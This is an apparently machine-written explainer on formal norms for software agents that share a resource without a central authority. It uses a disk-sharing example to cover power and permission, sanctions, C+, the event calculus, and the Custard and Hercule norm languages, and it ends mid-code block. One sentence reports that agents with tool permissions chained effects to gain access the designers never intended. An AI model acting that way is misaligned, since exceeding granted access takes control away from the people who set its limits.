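# Formal norms for software agents that share resources without a central authority

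## What does it take to share a resource when nobody is in charge?

A software agent is a program that acts for one party and whose internal workings other parties cannot inspect. Agents from different parties often need the same resource, such as a disk, a network link, or time on a scientific instrument. Within a company, an administrator decides who gets it, but between companies or strangers on the Web there may be no administrator. The agents then need rules that a program can execute and that anyone can later use to check what happened.

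People had to share resources without a central authority before today's AI agents existed. Singh (2012), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, describes the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories and universities share underwater vehicles, buoys and sensors. The Initiative does not own most of this equipment, and none of the parties has authority over the others. They had been arranging access "by phone call", and Singh doubted that this would work with thousands of participants and tens of thousands of instruments. The lack of a central authority is even clearer on the Web. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can have central control over agents that come from different developers.

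Agents can have rules without having an authority. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers independent agents that meet on the open internet through improvised channels, with no common protocol, no norms and no way to settle disputes. It argues that they do not form a society, however often they interact. Its remedy is a platform that sets the rules and penalises breaches. That works, but it puts somebody in charge again. The harder case is when the parties agree on rules with no platform above them.

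### One disk and three agents

Agent K keeps one shared disk. Agents P and Q act for two other parties, and either may ask for the disk. At most one of them may have access at a time. Seven acts make up the whole of their dealings:

| Act | Who performs it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | P or Q | Puts a request before K. Nobody gains access yet. |
| Grant | K | Gives the requester access, so that it may check the disk out. |
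| Deny | K | Closes the request and leaves the disk as it was. |
| Check out | The agent with the grant | Begins the actual use. From here on the agent owes a return. |
| Return | The agent that checked the disk out | Ends its access and frees the disk. |
| Release | An agent with a grant it has not used | Gives the grant up and frees the disk. |
| Revoke | K | Ends an agent's access before the agent has given it up. |

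Access begins when it is granted. If it began at check-out, K could grant the disk to both P and Q, and the grants alone would not determine which of them gets it.

Some schemes do not separate the grant from the check-out. *A Framework for Contractual Resource Sharing in Coalitions* (Sadighi Firozabadi, Sergot and colleagues, 2004) deals with universities, research centres and companies that pool their computing resources. There a grant can take the form of a signed certificate, and the resource counts as allocated once the owner has granted the request. This simplification hides the period when P has been granted the disk but is not using it, while Q waits. During that period P can release the grant, and K can revoke it with little disruption to anyone. Revoking it after the check-out is much messier, because P may be halfway through writing a file.

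### Three things that "no central authority" can mean

The agents may have no common owner. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, call a system of agents open when nobody outside an agent knows its internal architecture, the members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour. In such a system, nobody can write the rules for the disk into P's code and trust them to stay there, so P may break them, by accident or on purpose. The rules can refer only to what others can observe, such as messages and uses of the disk, because others cannot see P's intentions.

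The agents may also have no shared memory or clock, so each has only its own record of what it sent and received. Suppose P sends a release at about the same time as K sends a revocation. In K's record, P released a grant that K had already revoked, while in P's record, K revoked a grant that P had already released. Neither record is wrong, and the disk is free either way, but the order matters if the parties have agreed that K owes compensation for every revocation. Signatures and rules about message order can settle part of this.

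Or there may be no privileged enforcer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a decentralised institution in roughly these terms, as one with no single trusted authority that can make and enforce decisions for the group. In that case, nobody can halt P, undo its actions or fine it unless the parties have arranged for that.

The storage example lacks all three conditions, but in practice a system may lack only some of them. A company with several data centres owns all its machines and still has no perfect common clock. An online marketplace admits agents from a thousand owners but has one database and one firm that can close accounts. The research literature is not always careful about which conditions it gives up. Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues stress that their coalition members interact without centralised control, but their enforcement relies on a central gatekeeper, which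 releases a resource only to a user with a valid certificate from the owner. Their policies also carry start and end times to the second, which presupposes clocks that agree. Singh's peers have no authority over one another, but they belong to an organisation that hears complaints and can expel them. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) assumes for simplicity a single global record of who holds which rights. These are reasonable simplifications, but a reader should check which of the three conditions a result about decentralised sharing actually gives up.

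### Is K not the authority?

K is partly in charge of the one disk, since K decides who gets it. If K stops communicating, nobody new gets access, and rewording the rules won't change that.

K's authority covers only one disk. K has no say over a second disk kept by another party's agent, and it cannot tell P what to do on P's own machines. K's decisions count only because the parties agreed beforehand that they would, and K cannot change that agreement alone. The agreement also binds K. In Singh's model, the owner of an instrument may withdraw it from the shared pool only while nobody is using it. Singh also notes that an owner who authorizes a borrower takes on a liability. When K grants the disk to P, it uses its authority but also gives some of it away, because P now has a claim on K.

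### Norms, permissions and powers

A norm is a rule about what an agent may do (a permission), must do (an obligation) or must not do (a prohibition) towards another, and the agent may be able to break it. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) groups norms with money and ownership, which exist because people agree that they do. Such things do not physically hold anyone back, and they need a visible token, such as a banknote or a deed, so that people can observe and change them. K's grant is of this kind, and the message K sends is its token.

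Institutional power is the ability, under the rules, to change who is entitled to what by performing a specified act. Artikis and colleagues give the example of a chairperson who closes a meeting by banging the table with a wooden mallet. If anyone else did this, the meeting would go on. Similarly, K's message "granted to P" gives P access, but the same message from Q has no effect.

People often confuse power with permission. Suppose the rules forbid K to serve requests out of turn, but K grants the disk to Q even though P asked first. The grant still works, so Q has access and can check the disk out. K had the power to make the grant but not the permission, so K has committed a violation. Singh gives the example of a system administrator who can admit people by creating accounts but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator does so anyway, the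 account exists, though the organisation may later revoke it and punish the administrator.

An agent can also have permission to act without the power to achieve anything by it. Suppose P has asked for the disk and, before K answers, sends the same request again. No rule forbids this, but the second request changes nothing while K still has the first. Artikis and colleagues call such an act invalid, meaning that it is ineffective, whether or not it is also wrong.

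They add that there is no fixed link between power and permission. Some communities permit every use of a power and others forbid some uses, so whoever writes the rules has to choose. If the rules only forbid K to make a second grant while P has access to the disk, K could disobey and leave two agents writing to it. It is safer to give K no power to make a second grant during that time, so that the message is void. A prohibition may be enough for the order of the queue, since a grant out of turn is unfair to P but doesn't damage any data.

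Permission also has to be distinguished from obligation between two parties. If the rules merely permit K to grant requests, K can refuse every request from P without breaking them. The coalition framework of Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues therefore obliges each member to provide stated amounts over stated periods, and each member publishes a local policy that promises access accordingly. A member can still refuse a request that its own policy covers, but it then violates its obligation and usually has to take on another to make up for it, or else it breaks the whole contract. The member may not have meant to cheat, since the framework allows for enterprises that promise more than they have, as airlines do when they sell more tickets than seats.

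Finally, an agent may be physically able to do more than the rules allow, or less than they require. Marino and colleagues analyze the case of an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. When the broker goes bankrupt, it loses the power to sell, but it still has the goods and nothing physically stops it from selling them. If a creditor seizes the goods first, the broker still has a duty to sell what it no longer has. Both problems can occur with the disk. P may still have a working connection after a revocation, and K may owe P a disk that has just failed. The same paper cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face as a sign that agents with permission to use certain tools can chain their effects to gain access that the designers never intended.

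### Preventing a breach and answering one

Regimentation means building a system so that a forbidden act cannot take effect. For example, K's disk server can drop every write from an agent that has no current grant. Regimentation can also be done in the rules instead of the hardware, by making a second grant void. Artikis and colleagues describe both forms for an auction, where the auction house can stop an improper bid from being transmitted or change the definition of a valid bid so that the improper one has no effect.

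A sanction is a consequence that the rules attach to a violation. Suppose P checks the disk out, finds files there that belong to Q, and publishes them. K cannot prevent this, because it happens on P's machine, but the rules can suspend for a month P's power to request the disk. Singh similarly has the organisation regiment what happens inside it, making violations impossible, and rely on prohibitions, each of which needs a sanction, for what happens outside. For example, a borrower can alter an instrument's firmware even if the agreement forbids it. Artikis and colleagues think there are usually very few opportunities for effective regimentation, and researchers still disagree about how far a designer should try to make violations impossible.

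### Where these ideas come from

The field goes back to deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995, first version 1992), Jones and Sergot used the library regulations of Imperial College as their example. They argued that one needs some form of this logic whenever one has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. For example, an overdue book ought to be back in the library but is not. According to Artikis and colleagues, other researchers in the 1990s studied "social laws", sets of prohibitions that let agents coexist in one environment, while Jones and Sergot formalized institutional power. Electronic institutions appeared around 2000, with specifications that fix the roles, the permitted exchanges and the rules. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) describes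 ISLANDER, an early tool for designing them, as a system in which agents cannot violate the norms, and contrasts it with open systems, where an agent may break a norm if it prefers to accept the consequences. Researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012 to agree on definitions and open problems for what they called normative multi-agent systems. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, finds that recent work on agents built on language models has been rebuilding parts of this theory while drawing only partly on the original work.

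### Why an access list is not enough

Most computer systems already control access in a far simpler way. IEEE's *Permission* describes the usual form, a right that links a subject, an object and an operation. For the disk, one entry would be enough, "P, disk, write", and the server would look it up whenever somebody tried to write. K may well use such a list, changing the entry after each grant and each return and leaving the server to regiment access.

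The entry records who may enter now. Suppose it names P on Monday and Q on Tuesday. P may have returned the disk, K may have revoked the grant, or somebody with the server's password may have changed the entry without asking K. The list looks the same in all three cases. Security researchers study the right to change the list separately, as access control administration. *Access Control Administration with Adjustable Decentralization* describes a range of arrangements, from one powerful administrator to organisations with no administrator, where users manage their own data. An ordinary server is at the first end of that range, since whoever administers it can overwrite any entry, including the ones recording K's grants.

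Instructions can also arrive out of order. K removes P from the list and then adds Q, but the second instruction arrives first. For a moment both names are on the list, and both agents can write to the disk. A minute later the list is correct, but it doesn't show that they overlapped.

The list also doesn't record what the parties owe each other. P may still have to delete its copies after the return, and K may owe P something for cutting its work short. Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues give an example with storage. A provider has promised 100 gigabytes over days 1 to 10, and offers 50 for days 1 to 5 and another 50 for days 6 to 10. The amounts add up to 100, but the provider hasn't kept its promise, because the other party was free to claim all 100 on day 2. An access list would have shown that party's name for all ten days, with no sign of the broken promise.

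Adding a log, a password rule and a file of outstanding debts to the server would put somebody in charge of the three agents again. The server would hold the only copy of the log, its clock would decide the order of events, and its administrator would have the last word on all of it. Without such a server, K, P and Q have to agree in advance which act, by which agent and in which situation, leads to which new situation.

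## How is a sharing rule written as a transition system?

A transition system is a set of states, a starting state, and the steps that lead from one state to another. In chess, for example, the states are the positions on the board, the starting state is the opening position, and the steps are the legal moves. When the agreement between K, P and Q is written in this form, a state should contain every fact that some rule depends on, and nothing else. None of their rules depends on which files are on the disk, so the state omits the files. It includes pending requests, because K can only grant what somebody has asked for.

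Three variables are enough to describe the state. One is for the disk and has five possible values: free, granted to P, granted to Q, out with P, and out with Q. The other two show whether P and Q have a request pending. Granting access clears the agent's request, so an agent with access never has one pending, which leaves twelve possible states. The two agents can never have access at the same time, because the disk variable has only one value at a time.

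Each of the seven acts can occur only in a certain state and leads to another. The table lists the acts for P, and those for Q are the same with the names exchanged.

| Act | State it needs | State it produces |
|---|---|---|
| P requests | P has no access and no request pending | P's request is pending |
| K grants to P | The disk is free and P's request is pending | The disk is granted to P, and P's request is gone |
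| K denies P | P's request is pending | P's request is gone |
| P checks out | The disk is granted to P | The disk is out with P |
| P returns | The disk is out with P | The disk is free |
| P releases | The disk is granted to P | The disk is free |
| K revokes P's access | The disk is granted to P or out with P | The disk is free |

Anything that a row leaves out stays as it was. When K denies P, for example, the disk and Q's request do not change.

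Here is one run, starting with a free disk and no requests. Each row shows the state after the act.

| Step | Act | Disk | P's request | Q's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P requests | free | pending | none |
| 2 | Q requests | free | pending | pending |
| 3 | K grants to P | granted to P | none | pending |
| 4 | K grants to Q | granted to P | none | pending |
| 5 | P checks out | out with P | none | pending |
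| 6 | P returns | free | none | pending |
| 7 | K grants to Q | granted to Q | none | none |
| 8 | Q releases | free | none | none |

In step 4, K tries to grant the disk to Q while P has it. The disk isn't free, so the grant changes nothing. One could also leave such a step out of the system, which would suit software that blocks the message, as a chess program refuses an illegal move. But K can send any message at any time, and without the step the system wouldn't record the attempt. Artikis and colleagues accepted this limitation in one version of their specification of the contract-net protocol, in which a manager calls for bids on a task and awards it to one of the bidders. That version has no steps for ineffective acts, so its rules can't punish an agent for trying one.

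The three variables also leave out the order of requests. After step 2 both requests are pending, and the state would be the same if Q had asked before P. A rule that K must serve requests in order therefore needs another variable that shows who asked first. Artikis and colleagues see this as a general weakness of transition systems. What can happen next depends only on the present state, so any history that a rule needs has to be part of that state. In their contract-net specification, every state includes a record of the valid bids so far, because the manager's power to make an award depends on them. As a result, no run returns to an earlier state, whereas the disk returns to its initial state after step 8.

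Even with a variable for the order of requests, the table could not express the queue rule properly, because it has only one column for what an act needs. If K grants the disk out of turn, the table can only treat the grant as void or as unobjectionable, but the parties may want the grant to take effect and K to be held accountable for it.

### The floor control protocol

*A Protocol for Resource Sharing in Norm-Governed Ad Hoc Networks* (Artikis, Kamara and colleagues, 2004) presents a sharing protocol that can express this. An ad hoc network is one that devices form among themselves, without fixed infrastructure. The laws below come from the restatement of the protocol in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010).

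The word "floor" comes from meetings, where whoever has the floor may speak. In software for group work, floor control guarantees that only designated users can work on a shared object at any given moment. The floor control protocol has three roles. A subject requests the floor, releases it, and asks for operations on the resource. The chair assigns the floor to a subject for a certain period, and can extend the period or revoke the floor. The floor control server is the only participant that physically handles the resource. The Binary Floor Control Protocol, an Internet specification by Camarillo, uses the same three roles.

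In the storage example, K is both chair and server. If two agents split these roles, the server would need a way to determine whose requests to carry out. Artikis provides a law for this, under which a subject has the power to request an operation from the server only while the subject has the floor. P's write request would then depend on K's earlier act as chair, and K as chair would not access the disk.

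A state of the protocol assigns a value to each of these variables:

| Variable | Possible values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| role_of(A) | subject, chair, server | The role of agent A |
| requested(S) | A type of use, or null | What subject S has asked to do with the resource, if anything |
| holder(S) | true, false | Whether S has the floor |
| best_candidate | A subject | Who should get the floor next |
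| c_alloc(S) | A number | How many times in a row S has received the floor |
| sanctioned(A) | true, false | Whether A has broken a rule |

Artikis lets each application define the best candidate, which could be the subject with the earliest request or the most urgent one. The counter c_alloc goes up by one whenever S receives the floor and drops to zero when another subject receives it, so the state holds a single number instead of a list of past grants.

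Powers and permissions depend on these variables:

| Act | Power | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Subject S requests the floor | S has no request pending | Always |
| The chair assigns the floor to S | The floor is free and S is the best candidate | The floor is free, S is the best candidate, and S has not had the last three allocations |
| S asks the server to use the resource | S has the floor | S has the floor |

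A subject may ask for the floor at any time. Artikis gives the chair's obligation to assign the floor exactly the same conditions as its permission, so whenever the chair may assign the floor to S, it must. This explains why the protocol has no act of denial.

### A grant that works and breaks a rule

Suppose that K follows the floor control laws for the disk, and that the best candidate is whoever asked first. P has had the disk three times in a row because nobody else wanted it. P now asks a fourth time, and Q asks a minute later. The disk is free, P is the best candidate, and c_alloc(P) is 3. K has three options:

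| What K does | Power | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the disk to P | Yes | No | P has the disk, c_alloc(P) becomes 4, and K incurs a sanction |
| Assigns the disk to Q | No | No | Q does not get the disk, and K incurs a sanction |
| Assigns it to nobody | – | – | The disk stays free, and K has broken no rule |

In the first row K has the power but not the permission. The law on power has two conditions about the disk and the candidate, and both are true, so the grant takes effect. The law on permission also requires c_alloc(P) to be below 3, which it is not. A separate law sets sanctioned(K) to true whenever the chair assigns the floor without permission, whether or not the assignment works, so K is also sanctioned for trying to assign the disk to Q. Artikis used a program to compute every outcome of a forbidden assignment. The chair was sanctioned in all of them, but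 the subject got the floor in only some.

The third row shows a flaw in the laws, at least with this definition of the best candidate. K cannot lawfully give the disk to anyone. P remains the best candidate because its request is older than Q's, and the counter will not drop to zero until another agent gets the disk, which cannot happen while P is the best candidate. K can only leave the disk idle indefinitely or break the rule. Letting P withdraw its request, as the later IETF edition of the Internet protocol does for floor requests, would not be enough because P has no reason to withdraw. A better repair is to redefine the best candidate to exclude an agent with three allocations in a row when anyone else is waiting. The limit should also apply only when someone else is waiting, so that a lone user does not lose a disk that no one else wants.

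*Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, a tutorial by Artikis and Pitt on the same protocol, distinguishes power from permission differently. The chair has the power to assign the floor to any subject with a pending request, as long as the floor is free, but has permission to assign it only to the best candidate. In one of the tutorial's runs, the chair assigns the floor to a subject other than the best candidate. That subject still gets the floor for 60 units of time, and the chair incurs a sanction.

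The tutorial's version seems better for agents that cannot see each other's messages. Suppose K sends Q the message "granted to Q". Under the 2010 laws, Q has the disk only if Q was the best candidate, which depends on whether P asked earlier. Q cannot check that, so it may start writing to a disk it has no right to use. Under the tutorial's laws, Q can check its own pending request and has to trust only that the disk was free. It therefore makes sense to keep the conditions for a power few and visible to the agent that relies on it, and to put conditions about fairness into the permission.

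### Why power and permission need separate variables

A single variable, allowed(K, P), that is true when K may grant the disk to P is not enough to express the sharing rule. The variable would be false both for a second grant during P's access, which should be void, and for a grant out of turn, which should take effect but bring K a penalty.

With two variables, the same condition can have different effects depending on where the designer puts it. If the limit of three allocations appears only in the law on permission, K can exceed it and be penalised for it. If the limit also appears in the law on power, a fourth grant has no effect. When the limit appears only in the law on permission, the designer can change it from three to six without affecting which grants are valid.

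Two variables with two values each make four combinations, which Artikis and colleagues list in their contract-net study. All four occur with the disk:

| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| **With power** | K grants the free disk to the agent whose turn it is | K grants it out of turn, where the rules only forbid this |
| **Without power** | P repeats a request that is still pending | K grants the disk to Q while P has it |

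The contract-net specification makes permission coincide with power for simplicity, so only two of the four combinations can occur. A late bid, for instance, is both ineffective and forbidden. That would be harsh in a system where messages can be slow, since the agent may have sent its bid on time.

### How C+ turns laws into states and steps

The tables above are readable, but a computer cannot execute them. Artikis wrote the protocol in C+, a language for describing actions and their effects. A description in C+ has symbols for the facts in a state, which the literature calls fluents, and symbols for acts. A set of laws relates them. For K's power to grant the disk to P, the laws could look like this:

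```
caused power_grant(P) iff disk = free, pending(P)
grant(P) causes disk = granted(P) if power_grant(P)
grant(P) causes not pending(P) if power_grant(P)
inertial disk
inertial pending(P)
```

The first line is a static law, which relates facts within one state. In any state where the disk is free and P's request is pending, K has the power to grant the disk to P. The word "iff" also supplies a default, so K lacks the power when either condition fails. Nobody has to switch the power on or off, because it follows from the other facts.

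The second and third lines are dynamic laws, which relate a state to the next one. The full form of a dynamic law is "caused F if G after H", where F and G concern the new state, and H concerns the old state and the acts in between. The power in the second line is part of H, so it is checked in the old state. This matters because once the grant has taken effect, the disk isn't free and K no longer has the power.

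The last two lines express inertia, the principle that a fact persists unless something changes it. Written out, inertia for the disk is a dynamic law for each value u: "caused disk = u if disk = u after disk = u". If the disk was free before and is free now, then its being free now has a cause, namely that it was free before. This looks circular, but it works because of the way in which C+ selects the new state. Let s be the old state, ε the acts, and s′ a candidate for the new state. The step from s to s′ exists only if

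```
s′ = T(s′) ∪ E(s, ε, s′)
```

Here T(s′) is the set of facts that the static laws cause in s′, and E(s, ε, s′) is the set of facts that the dynamic laws cause in the step. The new state must contain exactly the facts that have a cause. In the first state of a run, however, stored facts need no cause, though derived facts, such as powers, still do.

Suppose that the disk is free, P's request is pending, and K grants the disk to P. Three candidates for the new state show how the test works:

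- The disk is still free. Inertia causes it to be free, but the grant causes it to be granted to P. It cannot be both, so this candidate fails.
- The disk is granted to Q. No law causes this, so the candidate fails.
- The disk is granted to P. The grant causes this, and inertia causes nothing, because the disk no longer has its old value. This candidate passes.

If Q sends the same message, no law gives it any effect, and inertia causes the disk to stay free. The designer doesn't have to specify that Q's message changes nothing, which is useful in practice because most acts leave most facts unchanged.

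Several acts may occur in the same step, so the choice of variables matters. Suppose K grants the disk to both P and Q in one step. With a single disk variable, the grants would give it two different values, so no such step exists. With a separate true-or-false variable for each agent, such as holder(P) and holder(Q), both could become true. The 2010 protocol avoids this because only the best candidate can receive a valid grant. Under the tutorial's laws alone, every subject with a pending request could receive one, so the designer would need a further law against simultaneous grants. The contract-net specification has such a law, which requires exactly one act in each step.

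The Causal Calculator, a program from the University of Texas, executes C+ descriptions. It translates the laws into formulas of propositional logic and passes them to a solver, which looks for truth values that satisfy them all. Each solution corresponds to a possible run. The program can predict the state that follows from a given sequence of acts, or find a sequence that leads to a given state, such as one in which Q has the disk. It can also work backwards to earlier events, which Artikis and colleagues suggest could help a crashed agent find out what happened before it restarted.

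### The event calculus

The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, describes the same changes without listing states. It starts from a record of acts with their times, which the literature calls a narrative. Rules specify which facts each act initiates or terminates. A fact holds at time T if some act initiated it before T and no act has terminated it since. For the disk, two such rules might be:

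```
grant(P) initiates access(P) at T if power_grant(P) holds at T
return(P) terminates access(P) at T if out(P) holds at T
```

Suppose that P requests the disk at time 1, K grants it at 3, P checks it out at 4, and P returns it at 9. To find out whether P has access at 7, a program looks for an earlier act that initiated access and finds the grant at 3. It then looks for an act that terminated access between 3 and 7 and finds none, so P has access at 7. The same search for time 12 finds the return at 9, so P no longer has access. The definition provides inertia, meaning that a fact persists until an act ends it.

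In the version Artikis and colleagues use, a fact does not yet hold at the moment an act initiates it, but it still holds at the moment an act terminates it. So P has no access at 3 and still has it at 9. They use this convention for deadlines. Suppose P must return the disk by time 20 and does not. At 20 a timeout event ends the obligation and also triggers a sanction if the obligation still holds. Because the obligation still holds at 20, P incurs the sanction. Under the opposite convention, the obligation would no longer hold at 20, so P would not be sanctioned.

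### Which language suits which job

Artikis and colleagues wrote the contract-net protocol in both languages and compared them, and neither came out ahead on everything.

| | C+ with the Causal Calculator | Event calculus in Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules define | An explicit transition system | What holds at each time, given a narrative |
| Computing the present state during use | Too slow in their tests | Fast enough, and it scaled better with more agents and rounds |
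| Planning and proving general properties | Yes, for small systems | Not in their implementation |
| Agents or tasks unknown in advance | Need a new translation into logic | No difficulty |

The main advantage of C+ is that its laws define a transition system, which many tools in computer science can analyse. Its main disadvantage was that it ran slowly in tests from the early 2000s, mostly because translating the laws into logic took a long time. Parts of the translation had to be redone whenever an agent joined or left, or a new task came up. The Causal Calculator also computed every fact in every state along the way, which is unnecessary if K only needs to know whether it may grant the disk now. Solvers and machines have improved greatly since then, but the method would still require parts of the translation to be redone after each such change.

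The event calculus was quicker because it looks up only what a question requires. It is also implemented in Prolog, a general logic programming language, so designers can define side conditions in Prolog. In the contract net, a bid for a map of Wales could answer a call for a map of the United Kingdom, and ordinary Prolog rules decided which tasks were close enough. Artikis and Pitt add that Prolog's tracing facility can show how a program reached an answer, while the Causal Calculator has nothing comparable. Such a trace would be useful to Q, which may need to know why its request was void.

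Artikis preferred C+ in 2010 because he considered its explicit transition system a very important advantage. He thought a single language that could do both jobs efficiently would be best, and pointed to early work on running a part of C+ in the style of the event calculus. For the disk, it is probably most practical to use a transition system to examine the agreement before anyone signs it, and the event calculus to work out each party's position afterwards. Somebody must then make sure that the two versions agree.

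### Limits of the model

All the laws above refer to a single state of the whole system. Artikis and colleagues say they take a "bird's eye view" of the agents. Their program shows every agent's powers and obligations at each moment, but they leave open whether a central server or the agents themselves should compute them. K, P and Q don't have this view. The variable best_candidate depends on the order of all the requests, and the agents may have received messages about them in different orders. Artikis and Pitt sketch an arrangement in which each agent runs its own copy of the rules, but the copies give the same answers only if the agents feed them the same events.

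Artikis leaves deadlines out of the 2010 version to keep the presentation short, but notes that a full specification should have them. Without a deadline, the chair K can always grant the disk later, so it never violates its obligation to assign the floor. The tutorial includes a clock among the variables and stores when each grant expires, and in the contract net a global clock produces the timeout events. Both need a clock that all parties accept. C+ also has no direct way to state that an agent may act until time t, so the designer has to define events that start and end the permission.

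The protocol also assumes one resource and one chair. Ad hoc networks have no central controller, and Ospina and Sánchez (2025) conclude in *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks* that methods designed for centralised systems cannot simply carry over to them. A chair brings back some central control over each resource. This keeps the laws simple, because nobody else can assign the floor, but makes the chair hard to punish. Artikis and Pitt consider one penalty that suspends the chair's power to assign the floor. If K is the only chair and loses that power, P and Q cannot get the disk either, so K's violation harms them most. A second chair would avoid this, but then both chairs could grant the same disk at once.

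## How can norms be computed from a record of events?

Agents can use the event calculus to compute who has the disk from a list of acts, so nobody needs to store the answer. They can compute the state of norms in the same way. The agents record events, such as "K granted the disk to P at time 3", and never change or delete an entry. They then query the record to find the state of each norm. To check whether P has failed to return the disk, for example, Q runs the query for broken return promises and gets either an entry for P with a time or an empty list.

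Any party with the record can run the query, so Q doesn't have to rely on K's account. The rules also don't have to list the orders in which events may happen. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a purchase involving a buyer, a seller and a bank. The purchase uses only six kinds of message but has 658 different complete runs, partly because messages can arrive out of order. Four commitments are enough to give the messages their meaning, and each mentions only the few events relevant to it.

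### The life of a norm

*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) treats a norm as an expectation that one agent, the expector, has of another, the expectee. The expectee is accountable to the expector for meeting the expectation. In a commitment, the expectee is usually called the debtor and the expector the creditor. Each norm has a condition (the antecedent) and an outcome (the consequent).

An event, such as K's grant, creates the norm. The norm becomes detached when its condition comes about, and from then on it applies unconditionally. If the condition can no longer come about, the norm expires and nobody owes anything under it. A detached commitment is discharged if the debtor delivers the outcome in time, and violated if the debtor can no longer do so. A detached prohibition is violated if the outcome occurs within the time limit, and discharged if it no longer can.

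Three norms for the disk show how this works. K's grant creates all of them, and P's check-out detaches them.

| | Commitment | Authorization | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | P will return the disk in time | K will let P use the disk | P must not publish Q's files |
| Accountable agent (expectee) | P, the debtor | K, which authorizes | P |
| Agent with the claim (expector) | K, the creditor | P | K |
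| Expired | The time for checking out has passed | The same | The same |
| Discharged | P returns the disk in time | K's server opens the disk to P in time | The period ends and P has not published them |
| Violated | The deadline passes without a return | K's server keeps P out (disputed) | P publishes them |

K is accountable for the authorization because the grant gives P a claim on K. Whether K can violate the authorization depends on the definition of a violation. Chopra and Singh assume that the access control software always lets in whoever has an authorization, so a violation is impossible in Custard. In *Hercule*, Christie, Chopra and Singh (2021) count it as a violation if, for instance, wrong access settings keep the authorized agent out. Their definition suits the disk better, because K runs the server and may turn P away, by mistake or on purpose, after granting it access.

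Custard's five states leave out two acts that matter for sharing. Singh (2025) explains in *Norms and Organizations*, a set of course slides, that the accountable agent may cancel a norm, possibly incurring a sanction, and that the agent with the claim may release the other from it. In the case of K's authorization, K cancels by revoking it, and P may release K from it. The designer has to write both acts into the conditions.

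### From states to queries

Custard is a language for writing such norms, with a compiler that turns them into database queries. The database has one table for each kind of event, and every entry has an identifier and a time. Let c be the event that creates a norm, r its condition and u its outcome. Chopra and Singh's definitions then amount to this:

```
created    = c
detached   = c and r
expired    = c except r

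commitment:     discharged = (c and u) or (r and u)
                violated   = (c and r) except u
authorization:  discharged = c and r and u
                violated   = never
prohibition:    discharged = (c and r) except u
                violated   = c and r and u
```

Unlike an authorization, a commitment can be discharged before its condition is met, so a merchant may ship the goods before the customer pays.

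"Except" is difficult to compute because the absence of an event has no obvious time. Suppose P checks the disk out at time 5 and has 24 units of time to return it. If the record shows no return at time 20, P isn't late yet, and a program that reported a violation then would have to retract it if P returned the disk on time. Custard therefore dates the absence of an event to the end of the period in which it was due. If P hasn't returned the disk by then, the violation occurs at 29, and no query reports it earlier. A return at exactly 29 is late, because periods include their first moment but not their last.

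With this rule, Chopra and Singh prove a property they call stability, which means that once a query has returned a state, such as a violation, it will always return that state. The proof assumes the record is complete up to the deadline. If P returned the disk at 20 but the entry reached the record only at 40, a violation reported at 30 would disappear.

Under this rule, an exception with no time limit can also keep a norm from ever taking effect. In the main example, a health data provider commits to giving a third party access if the patient has allowed it, "except" if the patient has revoked it. The revocation has no time limit, so the definitions, taken literally, date its absence to infinity, and the provider's duty never comes into force. The period for a revocation must end at some point, for instance when the third party asks for the data.

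Custard norms can refer to other norms and can count. One of Chopra and Singh's examples commits the provider to declaring a third party "out of compliance" if that party forwards patient data more than twice in a year. P and Q could use the same pattern for late returns. The compiler saves a lot of work, since Singh reports that the query for violations of a single commitment about a discounted sale is 413 lines long in SQL, the standard database language. Custard grew out of an earlier language for commitments alone, which Chopra and Singh (2015) presented in *Cupid*. They mention that a resource owner, like K, could use it to keep track of what it offered to share, with whom and until when.

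### Hercule and its health-record contract

Hercule brings this approach to a blockchain, a ledger that several parties keep jointly and that none of them can secretly alter. It runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a ledger for a known group of members, and uses the CouchDB database that comes with it. An event is a small document with a name, the agent that reported it, a time and some details:

```
"Store": { "$by": "H", "item": "Diagnosis", "$time": 3 }
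```

Here hospital H reports that it stored a diagnosis at time 3. A history is a larger document that records the events of one interaction, such as a patient's visit at time 1, the doctor's note at time 2 and the hospital's storage of that note at time 3. Agents can add events to a history but cannot change the events already in it. A norm is a set of states, each with a logical formula over the events of one history. More than one formula can be true at once, so a norm can be in several states at the same time.

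Christie and colleagues compare this with Bitcoin, which records payments but not balances, so users add up the payments themselves. Hercule likewise puts only events on the ledger. Its compiler writes a short JavaScript test for each state of each norm, and the database applies the test to every history when somebody queries that state. Agents only have to compute the norms relevant to them, whereas most smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically, run on every node.

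The example contract has four norms. The hospital commits to storing the records of a visit (StoreData) and to deleting them on request (DestroyData). The patient authorizes a recipient to receive an item (Access). The patient prohibits the hospital from sharing anything not covered by such an authorization (Confidentiality).

In the article's text, N3 (Access) is a prohibition and N4 (Confidentiality) is an authorization, but in the code these types are reversed. The code makes more sense, because its prohibition refers to the authorization as an exception.

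The code for Access has a more serious problem. It lists the patient's GrantAccess, the recipient's later RequestAccess and a RevokeAccess between the two, all under "created", with nothing to negate the revocation. It also lacks a detached state, although Confidentiality refers to one. Christie's dissertation, *Information-based Decentralized Systems* (2022), contains a corrected version, in which the grant creates the norm and the request detaches it unless a revocation comes between them. The hospital discharges the norm by sharing the item within ten units of time after the request.

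### The access norm for the disk

In the health contract the request comes after the grant, so it corresponds to P's check-out in the storage example and not to P's request. The translation also needs an event that K records when its server lets P in, here called Open:

```
authorization Access(K -> P):
  created:     K.Grant{P} @ t
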